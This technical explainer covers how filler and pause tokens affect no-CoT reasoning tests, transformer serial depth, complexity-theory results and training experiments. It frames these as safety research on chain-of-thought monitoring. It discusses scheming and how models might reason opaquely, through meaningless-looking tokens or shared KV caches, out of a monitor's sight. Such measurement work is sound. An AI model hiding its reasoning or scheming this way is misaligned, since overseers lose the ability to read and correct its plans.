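# Filler tokens and output length in tests of reasoning without chain of thought

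## What a test without chain of thought measures, and where extra tokens enter it

Large language models solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. In a no-CoT test, the model must answer without writing any reasoning, and its score serves as an estimate of how much it can work out internally. Filler is text with no bearing on the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. It complicates the estimate because some models get more answers right when a tester adds it.

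Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on arithmetic problems of this sort:

```
(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))
```

The asterisk stands for multiplication and the double slash for division rounded down to a whole number. −35 times 23 is −805. Dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1901. The left-hand bracket is 133, and 133 minus −1901 is 2034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before, while 77 minus −56 can be done at any point before the last step. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest such chain, which here is five. In a no-CoT test, the model has to produce 2034 straight away, without writing down the intermediate results as it would in a chain of thought.

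### How one position can use what another computed

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Almost all current models are transformers, networks that keep a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream at every token position. The network is a stack of layers (94 in the open-weight model Qwen3-235B), and each layer reads the vector at every position and adds something to it. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. At the end of the pass, the network turns the vector at the last position into a prediction of the next token.

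Attention moves information between positions. In each layer, every position produces a query, a key (roughly a label) and a value (roughly the content). The network compares each position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and where they match well, the position takes in much of the corresponding value. Because no position can read from later ones, the network does not need to recompute earlier positions when a new token arrives. It stores their keys and values in a KV cache, where later positions can read them.

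Suppose twenty dots follow the sum. The dots mean nothing, but the network has a residual stream at each one and runs all its layers there. At one of the dots, the lower layers could take −35 and 23 from the question and compute their product, and a higher layer at the position where the answer begins could then use the product. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) observed information moving this way, from question to filler to answer, in two large open-weight models. The dots have to come after the question because at each position the network can attend only to that token and earlier ones. Neither that paper nor *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found a gain from filler placed before the question.

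Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. In a standard transformer, it can return to the first layer only when the model picks a token and that token is fed back in as input. A token that the tester fixed in advance can't carry information back this way, because the model's computation didn't influence it.

Most of what follows depends on the distinction between fixed filler and self-written tokens. Fixed filler is text set by the tester that is the same for every question and contains no information about the question. Self-written tokens are tokens the model generates before or within its answer, whether or not they look meaningful. In a standard transformer, fixed filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but adds almost no serial depth, while self-written tokens can add serial steps.

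### Why safety researchers forbid the written working

Developers monitor AI agents partly by reading what the agents write. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one model reviews another model's actions and the reasoning text where that model plans them. This works to the extent that the agent has to write out the reasoning that matters.

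*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) argues that the transformer architecture forces sufficiently long serial reasoning to pass through the chain of thought. It defines opaque serial depth as the serial depth counted only along paths that do not pass through readable text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to calculate this depth from a model's design before training begins. A trained model may use that depth well or badly, so only testing the model can show how much reasoning it does without readable text.

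When a model can plan or calculate without writing out its reasoning, a monitor has less to read. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt treats this opaque reasoning ability as a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. He uses mathematics without chain of thought (no-CoT) as a proxy for the ability and reports the result as a no-CoT time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model solves 50% of the time without written reasoning.

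Recent evaluations show a jump in this kind of ability. According to UK AISI's December 2026 results, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. No model the institute had previously tested could solve problems longer than about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind those results, concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because so much depends on no-CoT scores, it matters exactly what the tests allow.

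### Where tokens can stand between question and answer

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) distinguishes three ways to test a model on a question: with a chain of thought, with filler, and with an immediate answer. Actual tests don't fit these categories as neatly. For the sum above, extra tokens can enter at seven places.

| Place | Who chooses the tokens | Can they depend on the question? | Can they carry the model's own results? |
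|---|---|---|---|
| Chat formatting and the label "Answer:" | Developer and tester | No | No |
| Filler in the prompt ("Filler: 1 2 3 …") | Tester | No | No |
| Filler at the start of the model's reply | Tester | No | No |
| The sum, repeated | Tester | Yes, as a copy | No |
| A preamble before the number | Model | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning that the provider hides | Model | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier tokens of the answer (the "20" in 2034) | Model | Yes | Yes |

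Filler in the prompt is the simplest case. Greenblatt's prompt opens with an instruction to answer immediately, then gives the problem, then a line that counts from 1 to some number N. The count can take more than N tokens because some tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) use extra tokens for the spaces. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting from 1 to 100 takes about 200 tokens. Greenblatt notes that even the baseline, where N = 0, has a small number of filler-like tokens between the problem and the answer by default. Uplift is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to this baseline.

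Instructions can have the same effect when they come after the question. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a test whose questions require several linked facts. One of its prompts follows the question with "Reply with exactly one word: the physicist's surname. Nothing else." This adds a dozen or so tokens, which also carry a little information because they specify the kind of answer wanted.

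A tester can also write the beginning of the model's reply, called a prefill, and make the model continue from there. Baherwani and colleagues prefilled the filler and then the label "Answer:", so that the next thing the model could write was the number. Brauer and colleagues used a prefill to stop Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason before it answers, from reasoning first. They opened its reply with an empty reasoning block, as if it had already finished. Filler in the prompt and filler in a prefill work in much the same way, since both add tokens after the question that the model did not choose, although training may lead a model to treat the two turns of a conversation differently. Some providers don't permit prefills, and Baherwani and colleagues could not use them with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5.

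Pfau and colleagues count repeating the question as filler, and Greenblatt tested it alongside counting sequences. But it does not meet the definition of fixed filler, because the text differs from one question to the next. Unlike dots, a second copy of the question lets the model use the "−68" at the far end of the sum when it processes "77", which it cannot do in the first copy. But the tester wrote the copy before the model computed anything, so, like dots, it cannot add serial depth by carrying an intermediate result back to the first layer.

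A model told to give only a number may still write a short preamble, and it chooses those tokens itself. Some testers ask the model to write filler before its answer. In Brauer and colleagues' test, Kimi K2.5 did so in 71% of attempts, after being given examples and an instruction not to reason in words. When Baherwani and colleagues asked two Claude models to write a counting sequence before the answer, Opus 4.5 wrote out explicit reasoning in roughly 60% of its outputs and Opus 4.6 in roughly 90%. Even if a model writes only dots, as asked, they differ from prefilled dots because the model could have written something else or stopped at any point, and where it stops may depend on the problem.

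Reasoning that the provider hides is harder to check. Many commercial models reason in text that customers never see. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, does not recommend publishing this text, because doing so could pressure developers to sanitise it. A tester using a provider's programming interface can switch the reasoning off, as Baherwani and colleagues did, and check the provider's count of reasoning tokens. The Astra blog post relies on that count. The models were told to give the final answer on the "very first token", and the interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 samples from each of two models. The author adds that nothing resembling reasoning appeared in the output and that Astra still got some of the hardest questions wrong. This is decent evidence that the models did no hidden reasoning, though an outsider cannot verify the provider's count.

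The easiest source of extra tokens to overlook is the answer itself. Depending on the tokenizer, 2034 may be one token or several. If it is split into "20" and "34", the model can read the "20" it has already written while working out the rest. The product of two four-digit numbers, another common test item, has seven or eight digits, and longer answers leave even more room for this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* lists 31 of the 37 benchmarks it uses as single-forward-pass tasks and the other 6 as generation tasks, which require a longer output.

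### "Immediately" and "in one forward pass"

Greenblatt's time-horizon post explains answering "immediately" as answering in a single forward pass. The two are equivalent for a one-token answer with no preamble and no hidden reasoning. Otherwise they differ, because "immediately" describes the text and "a single forward pass" describes the computation. A model that writes the tokens "20" and "34" with nothing before them has answered immediately, but it has used two forward passes, and the second could build on the result of the first. If the prompt contains 300 numbers of filler, the first token of the answer still comes from one forward pass, but that pass processes many more positions in parallel than it would without the filler. The phrase "one forward pass" doesn't specify the number of positions.

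The phrase does not specify the depth of the computation either. Fortune (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, in which the network sends its vectors through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Under Redwood Research's method, the opaque serial depth of such a model is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. Looping need not make a model unusually deep, since sixty layers run twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers. OpenAI's researchers also said in response to the reports that the company had limited its use of looping. Still, a forward pass of a looped model can be compared with one of a standard transformer only if the number of loops is known.

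It is unclear what a no-CoT score measures unless the test fixes its token allowance, which is the number and kind of tokens permitted between the end of the question and the answer. Two tests that both forbid written reasoning can have very different allowances, and the resulting error can go either way. If the model manages to write some tokens of its own before answering, the score overstates its silent ability, because the result depends partly on that text. If the allowance is close to zero, the score may understate what the same model can do in ordinary use, where tool output and boilerplate often come between an instruction and the action that follows. A tester can't simply attribute the difference in scores to extra computation, and Baherwani and colleagues decline to do so, because inserted tokens also shift positions and attention patterns.

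## Why fixed filler adds parallel work but not serial depth

A transformer's computation forms a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. The grid below is for a four-layer model whose input is a three-token question followed by three dots and the label "Answer:".

```
            question        filler         label
            t1  t2  t3      .   .   .      Answer:
layer 4     o   o   o       o   o   o      o  --> first token of the answer
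layer 3     o   o   o       o   o   o      o
layer 2     o   o   o       o   o   o      o
layer 1     o   o   o       o   o   o      o
```

Each cell is the update that one layer makes to the residual stream at one position. The layer computes this update using only the residual stream after the row below, at the same position and at positions further left. Information therefore moves up exactly one row at a time, either staying in its column or moving any distance to the right.

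A chain of dependent cells can therefore have at most four members, because each cell lies one row above the previous one and there are only four rows. A chain can skip the dots or pass through them, for example by running through layer 1 at t3, layer 2 at the first dot, layer 3 at the third dot and layer 4 at the label. The grid has 16 cells without dots, 28 with three dots and 1,216 with 300 dots, but the longest chain has four cells in each case.

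The extra cells still help because each layer has a limited number of attention heads and a limited width, so it can gather and process only a limited amount of information at one position. For the sum in the previous section, the model could compute 77 minus −56 at one dot and −35 times 23 at another, in the same rows. But it can't divide −805 by 30 until it has −805. If that product first appears in row 10, any column that uses it must do so in row 11 or higher. If each operation takes two layers, the chain of five needs ten layers, however many dots the tester adds.

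This is a limit on layers, and a model can sometimes shorten a chain of reasoning steps to fit under it. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven dependent additions, but adding them in pairs, and then adding the pair sums in pairs, takes three rounds. A model can also work ahead. If the next step depends on a digit it hasn't computed yet, ten dots can carry out the step for all ten possible digits, and a later layer can pick the result that applies. The work grows quickly, since working three such steps ahead means covering 1,000 combinations. Sheffield and colleagues note that complexity theorists doubt there is any good general way to trade a modest amount of extra width for less depth. Still, a gain from filler on a problem with a long chain is not evidence of extra serial depth, because the dots may have let the model use a shortcut to finish one of the steps in fewer layers.

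### What a self-written token adds

A token that the model writes itself can carry a result back to layer 1, so the model can use all its layers again to build on that result. If a model with L layers writes m tokens before the final one, its longest chain of serial computation can run through (m + 1) × L layers. In a 60-layer model, one such token raises the limit from 60 layers to 120, and ten raise it to 660.

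The model reaches this limit only if each token carries a result that the next part of the computation needs. A token that the model would write regardless of the question carries no such result, so ten fixed filler dots leave the longest serial chain at 60 layers.

A token also carries little information. One token chosen from a vocabulary of V conveys at most log₂ V bits, which is just under 17 bits for a vocabulary of 129,000. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) gives about the same figure for a vocabulary of 150,000. The residual stream holds far more. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates a vector's capacity as its width times the number of bits per entry. For a width of 7,000 and 16-bit entries, that is 112,000 bits, equivalent to the capacity of about 6,600 tokens.

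Ordinary reasoning text uses little of the 17 bits. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) measured how uncertain each token is, given the text before it, in reasoning written by the open-weight model QwQ-32B. The average was between 1.0 and 1.3 bits per token, depending on the token's role. Nobody had asked the model to be compact, so these averages describe typical prose rather than the most a token could carry.

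Seventeen bits can distinguish about 130,000 values, which is enough for many intermediate results, including −805 and −1901. Later positions can still attend to earlier columns through the KV cache, so the 17-bit limit applies only to what the token must carry back to the bottom of the grid.

### Filler and the class TC⁰

Theorists have turned the grid argument into theorems by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

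- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n (in other words, polynomially).
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which check whether more than a given number of their inputs are on.

In plain words, a large team can solve a TC⁰ problem in a fixed number of rounds, however long the problem is. The team can grow with the problem, and in each round every member can count the votes of any number of others.

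One problem in TC⁰ is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Threshold gates can count the ones in a few rounds. Based on unproved conjectures, theorists believe that some other problems lie outside TC⁰, including determining whether a path connects two points in a network, working out the combined effect of a long list of reshufflings, and evaluating a logical formula with nested brackets. Nested formulas resemble the arithmetic problems in Greenblatt's test, with true and false in place of numbers. If the conjectures hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate such formulas at every length without writing anything down.

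Pfau and colleagues showed that filler doesn't change this, as long as the amount of filler is polynomial in n. They use an earlier result that a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate a transformer. Suppose the circuit needs N³ gates for N tokens. Adding n² dots to a question of n tokens gives N = n + n², which is at most 2n², so the circuit needs at most 8n⁶ gates. That is much more than n³ but still polynomial, and the depth is the same as before. The transformer with filler therefore stays inside TC⁰.

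Filler probably does help with problems within TC⁰, and Pfau and colleagues link this benefit to nested quantifiers. A quantifier is a phrase such as "there is a number in the list" or "for every number in the list". For example, the question of whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero has three nested quantifiers: there is a first number, a second, and a third such that the sum is zero. A list of n numbers has about n³ combinations to check, but one layer of attention compares positions only in pairs. With n³ filler tokens, the model could give each combination its own position. In general, k nested quantifiers call for n^k filler tokens. Pfau and colleagues also trained small models on the three-number problem, with and without filler.

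Since all the dots are identical, the model can only use a dot's position to determine which combination to check there. For a list of ten numbers labelled 0 to 9, dot 472 could stand for the numbers labelled 4, 7 and 2. Pfau and colleagues were not sure that standard position encodings would let a transformer convert positions to combinations this way for every input length.

It was also unclear whether a transformer with filler could solve every problem in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that it can in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* ("padding" is their word for filler). Their proof uses the fact that a logical formula with a fixed number of variables can express any TC⁰ problem if the formula may include majority votes. Each filler token stands for one way of assigning input positions to the variables. Layer by layer, the model works out at each of these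 tokens which parts of the formula are true, starting with the innermost. To check "there is an i such that…", attention averages the results at the n tokens that differ only in i. If the average is above zero, some value of i works.

The construction needs n^k filler tokens for a formula with k variables, and one layer for each level of nesting in the formula. More filler therefore allows more variables, but deeper nesting still requires more layers.

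Merrill and Sabharwal then let the model run a block of its layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions grows like (log n)^d, the model with filler solves exactly the problems in TC^d, which are those solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows at that rate. With d = 1, the model can decide whether a path connects two points in a network. It can first find all pairs of points one step apart, then up to two steps, then four, and so on. A network of 1,000 points takes about ten rounds, and one of a million takes about twenty.

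### Whether more filler can replace missing layers

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gives the most direct result on this question. It proves that for any number of layers, transformers with some larger number can solve more problems, even if both get any polynomial amount of filler (which the paper calls pause tokens). The result applies to transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of bits. The proof uses a 1986 theorem about circuits and doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

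They also proved that filler lets the same kind of transformer solve more problems. Without filler, a circuit whose size is some fixed power of the input length can simulate the model, and some problems solvable by constant-depth circuits need more gates than that. With filler, the model can solve all the problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the threshold gates. They prove this by giving every gate and wire of a circuit its own pause token and using two transformer layers to carry out each layer of the circuit. The proof that the gain is strict allows a different model for each input length.

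If the precision grows with the logarithm of n, the model with filler can compute every function in TC⁰. The extra bits matter because counting up to n takes about log₂ n bits. But London and Kanade could not prove that the model needs filler to do this, because too little is known about what small threshold circuits cannot compute. The usual claim that filler extends what transformers can compute has therefore been proved only for fixed precision.

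These proofs all use simplified transformers, so the results might have depended on the simplifications. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, assume that attention goes only to the best-matching positions, while real models use softmax attention, which spreads some weight over all positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that once a model has polynomial filler, the assumptions that matter are its depth and whether its precision is fixed or grows with the input. The type of attention doesn't matter, and neither does the width, provided each position has enough bits to hold its own address.

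| What the transformer has | Problems it can solve | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers, polynomial filler, fixed precision | AC⁰ | London and Kanade |
| Fixed number of layers, polynomial filler, growing precision | TC⁰ | Merrill and Sabharwal; London and Kanade |
| The same, with layers repeated about (log n)^d times | TC^d | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Fixed number of layers, polynomially many self-written tokens | P (everything solvable in polynomial time) | Earlier work cited by London and Kanade |

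### What the theorems leave open for a single model

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a test uses one model and questions of perhaps a few hundred tokens. At any fixed length, a large enough lookup table solves any problem, so a problem's complexity class doesn't rule out a solution. For example, finding a path is probably outside TC⁰, in which case a model with a fixed number of layers would have to fail at some size. But if twenty rounds are enough for a million points, a 60-layer model might handle every network that fits into its input. The same model could also fail on a problem inside TC⁰, because membership only means that some fixed number of layers is enough, and the problem could need 600.

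The proofs also use far more filler than the tests do. For a question of 200 tokens, n³ is eight million, while testers typically add a few hundred tokens. Svete and colleagues note that the existing constructions don't show how little padding a given problem needs. No theorem establishes whether 300 dots should help with any particular arithmetic problem.

Finally, these proofs show that suitable weights exist by setting them by hand, so that each blank token does its own part of the computation. London and Kanade state that they have no theoretical result on whether training would find such weights. If a model doesn't benefit from filler, the task may therefore have no useful parallel part, or the model may never have learned to use the filler tokens.

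The grid argument holds for every input length and every number of layers, so it doesn't have these gaps. Its weakness is that it treats a layer as a single step. A layer contains several operations that depend on one another, and one of them gets slightly deeper as the input gets longer.

### Opaque serial depth in numbers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth rather than a count of layers, because it isn't clear what counts as a layer. A normalisation step, for example, might or might not be one. They define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. The limit on size excludes giant lookup tables, which can be very shallow.

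Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but the network's own operations give an upper bound on its depth. Applying a function to a single number adds 1 to the depth, and so does combining two numbers. Summing n numbers adds log₂ n, rounded up, because the circuit can sum them in pairs. A small layer in which each neuron takes four inputs therefore has depth 4: one for the multiplications, two for the addition and one for the function applied to the result. The count restarts at every point treated as readable, normally each token, and the opaque serial depth is the largest count reached.

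For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

opaque serial depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream and S is the length of the input in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The expression in parentheses is the cost of one layer, and most of it comes from six sums:

- Three sums run over the width, at a cost of ⌈log₂ d⌉ each.
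- One runs over the inner width of the feed-forward part, which the formula takes to be four times d. It costs ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 2.
- One compares a query with a key, each about 128 numbers long, and costs 7.
- One is the sum that attention takes over all positions, which costs ⌈log₂ S⌉.

Smaller operations add 8, and 2 + 7 + 8 makes the 17 in the formula.

Filler affects only the sum over positions. For example, a model might have 60 layers and a width of 7,000, with 300 filler tokens lengthening its input from 200 to 500 tokens. The width contributes 4 × 13 = 52, since log₂ 7,000 rounds up to 13. The input length contributes its own log₂, which rounds up to 8 at 200 tokens and 9 at 500.

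| Input | Cost of one layer | Depth over 60 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 52 + 8 + 17 = 77 | 4,620 |
| 500 tokens | 52 + 9 + 17 = 78 | 4,680 |

The filler makes the input two and a half times as long but adds only about 1.3% to the depth. Part of that increase comes from rounding, since going from 300 tokens to 500 would add nothing. Doubling the depth with filler alone would take an input of 2⁸⁵ tokens, whereas a single informative token written by the model allows a second pass of more than 4,600 steps.

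The extra 60 steps also do little to help reasoning. They amount to one more round of addition inside each layer's attention, where the model combines information from different positions, but they don't give it another layer to act on the result.

Models with restricted attention gain even less depth. Most layers in the Gemma 3 models attend only to a window of recent tokens, so only the remaining layers get deeper as the input grows. In the smallest model, four of the 26 layers attend to the whole input. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Going from 200 to 500 tokens adds about 26 steps to roughly 11,475, an increase of 0.2%.

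The depth figures depend heavily on the counting rules. For that smallest model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490, while Redwood Research calculates 1,954. Redwood allows a gate to be any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can replace several. Depths are comparable only when counted under the same rules. For models whose designs are secret, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a known model's depth.

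Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if it comes from the vocabulary whose meaning the model learned from human text, even if later training has made the model's reasoning hard to follow. A dot that the model writes itself therefore resets the count of opaque serial depth just as a clear sentence would. If a model managed to pass results along in tokens that look meaningless, its opaque serial depth would not change. The measure puts a bound on what a model can do between two tokens, so a tester still has to count the tokens the model writes.

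### Looped models and shared caches

In standard attention, information rises one row at a time. In a classic recurrent network, however, each position passes its state to the next position within the same layer, so every extra token, including filler, can lengthen the chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the depth of such networks can grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Some recent models mix attention with layers related to recurrent networks. Kimi K3, for example, uses DeltaNet layers, which usually process tokens one after another. Sheffield and colleagues rate the increase in depth as moderate, because a much shallower parallel computation can produce the same results.

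A looped model can run more layers in sequence without adding parameters. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters whose middle block of layers can run any number of times before the model produces a token. With 32 repetitions, its effective depth is 132 layers. The number of layers in the design therefore no longer limits how many steps the model can run in sequence. Filler alone still adds only parallel work, provided each repetition reads only what the same or an earlier repetition produced at other positions.

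Sharing the KV cache between repetitions can remove this limit. Normally each repetition stores its own keys and values. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues also tried a cache with 16 slots per token, in which repetition 17 overwrites what repetition 1 had stored. Suppose the model runs 32 repetitions for one token and then starts on the next:

1. Slot 1 of the first token now holds what repetition 17 stored there.
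2. In its first repetition, the second token reads slot 1, so it starts with a result that already has about 16 repetitions behind it.
3. The second token builds on that result and stores its own repetition 17 in slot 1, where the third token reads it.

On the grid, information now moves to the right and down. Each additional token can add about 16 repetitions to the chain, so 300 tokens could add about 4,800. Geiping and colleagues say that this makes the computation deeper than one would expect from the number of repetitions. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that depth would grow linearly with the number of tokens. The tokens could all be dots, because the result travels through the cache rather than the text.

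Whether fixed filler could add serial depth this way depends on the order of processing. The second token can read repetition 17 of the first only if the first has already reached that repetition, as it has when a model generates text one token at a time. If the model processes a prompt in parallel, all positions go through repetition 1 together, and slot 1 doesn't yet contain anything from repetition 17. A chain that grows with every token can't run in parallel, so a model would have to process filler one token at a time to gain depth from it. In such a model, dots in the prompt might add only width, while dots that the model writes itself might add depth even if it writes them by rote.

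It is also unclear whether a model would use this path. Geiping and colleagues found that sharing the cache did not lower their model's score on a conversation benchmark. This suggests sharing does little harm, but it doesn't show that the model reasons across tokens this way.

Outsiders know too little about GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses loops, to apply the argument to it. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that figure covers a whole response, it rules out a chain that grows with every token. If it covers a single token, whether such a chain is possible depends on how Astra's repetitions share their cache, which Pachocki doesn't mention in the quoted statement.

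## Training models to use filler and pause tokens

Pfau and colleagues trained small models on 3SUM to test whether training can find weights that use filler. 3SUM is the previous section's problem of whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. In their version, each item in the list is a row of digits, and items are added digit by digit without carrying, so 7 + 3 gives 0.

### One pair of numbers for each dot

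For the list A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27, the answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 00. Their first digits sum to 10 (1 + 7 + 2), as do their second digits (0 + 3 + 7), and only the last digit of each sum is kept. Testing every group of three takes only four checks here, but a list of twelve has 220 such groups. For longer lists, it takes less computation to add up the pairs and look for an item that would bring each sum to 00. Four items make six pairs, so six dots are enough.

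| Dot | Pair | Sum | Item needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| 2 | A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| 3 | A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| 4 | B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

In one layer, each dot reads its two items from the question and stores their sum. In the next layer, each dot searches the question for the third item it needs. The position where the answer begins then checks whether any dot found one. The dots work in parallel, so three layers are enough in principle whether the list has four items or twelve. The method needs about n² dots for n items, compared with n³ in the general construction, because attention does the search for the third item.

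Pfau and colleagues trained a scaled-down version of Llama, with 34 million parameters and four layers, from random weights on ten million examples. They added position labels to the items to make the task easier. With six three-digit items, models learned the task with or without dots. With twelve, the model with dots reached 100% accuracy, while the model without them reached 66%, which the paper describes as near random. The model without dots went through its training data 25 times, and the model with dots went through its data five times.

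The gap appears only when the problem is too hard for a four-layer model to solve directly. With lists of eight, for example, dots made a difference only once the items were six digits long. A larger model would need a harder problem. Pfau and colleagues expected integer addition to be too simple for large models to benefit from filler tokens, but some recent models do gain from them on nested arithmetic.

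Pfau and colleagues also tested whether the model was using the dots. They froze a model trained on lists of 14 items and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the method above, since 14 items make 91 pairs and the model had 184 dots. On an easier version that models can solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

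Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model of the same design and found that where it produced a dot, its second most likely token was often a number from the omitted working. Half of its training examples contained written working, so this may partly reflect text the model had learned to produce. London and Kanade report a similar contrast on parity, which two-layer transformers learned with pause tokens but appeared unable to learn without them.

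Extra tokens can also help simply because they come after the whole question. In 2SUM-Transform, the other task Pfau and colleagues used, the model has to count the pairs that add up to zero, which a transformer can normally do at once. But every digit in the list has been shifted by some amount, and only the last token of the question identifies the shifts. The model can't undo them while processing the list, but it can use the positions after the last token to do so.

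The best of five runs reached 93.6% accuracy with extra tokens, 95.1% with the undisguised list written out, and 78.7% with neither. The 78.7% is only slightly better than the 75% that models reached early in training, apparently by learning which answers are common. The extra tokens repeated the disguised list with dots in between, so unlike fixed filler, they differed from question to question.

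### Why the demonstrations had to be parallel

Models trained on 3SUM with only dots between the problem and the answer never learned to use the dots. On lists of length 14, three runs from different starting weights all stayed at about 71% accuracy, the same as without dots. The only feedback in such training is one True or False per list, which doesn't show what any particular dot should compute.

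In the successful runs, half of the training examples contained written-out pair sums instead of dots. When a third item completed a pair, the text listed that item instead of the sum. These examples gave the model feedback at each position on the results it had to compute in the examples with dots, so it could reuse the same computation there.

This transfer is possible because the pair sums don't depend on one another. A model can work out that A + C is 74 whether or not it has already written that A + B is 11. In ordinary written reasoning, by contrast, each step tends to build on the last. Pfau and colleagues imitated this with demonstrations that check the first digits of a group of three numbers, then check the second digits only if the first digits add up to zero. For the list 15, 75, 22 and 13, the first digits of A, B and C add up to zero but the second digits add up to 2, so the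 demonstration moves on to B, C and D, where both add up to zero.

A model that writes this text can read each result before choosing the next step. It can't do this with dots, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer. The step at a given position also changes from list to list, so there is no fixed computation for the model to learn at each dot.

Eight of nine runs trained on a mixture of these demonstrations and dots did no better with dots than a model without any. The remaining run scored above 95% on lists of ten, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of its dots, so most of the dots added little.

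### Pause tokens from pretraining onwards

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, moved from puzzles to ordinary language tasks. They added a pause token to the vocabulary and trained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters from scratch, with and without pauses, on 200 billion tokens of web text. In the pause version, pauses inserted at random places made up a tenth of the training text, and the model was trained to predict only the real tokens. Both versions processed the same number of tokens, so the pause version was trained on 10% less real text.

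Goyal and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a particular task) with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer, and used the same number in the test. They also tried using pauses in only one of the two training stages. The table gives the larger model's scores in per cent. Where fine-tuning included pauses, it shows the better of the results for 10 and 50 pauses.

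| Benchmark | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (recalling facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
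| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses at both stages, the model improved on every benchmark except HellaSwag. It gained 19.5 points on SQuAD, 7.9 on CommonsenseQA and less than 4 on each of the others. GSM8K, the benchmark closest to the arithmetic in no-CoT tests, improved by one point, and scores varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points between repeated runs. Picking the better of two pause counts also slightly inflates the pause models' scores.

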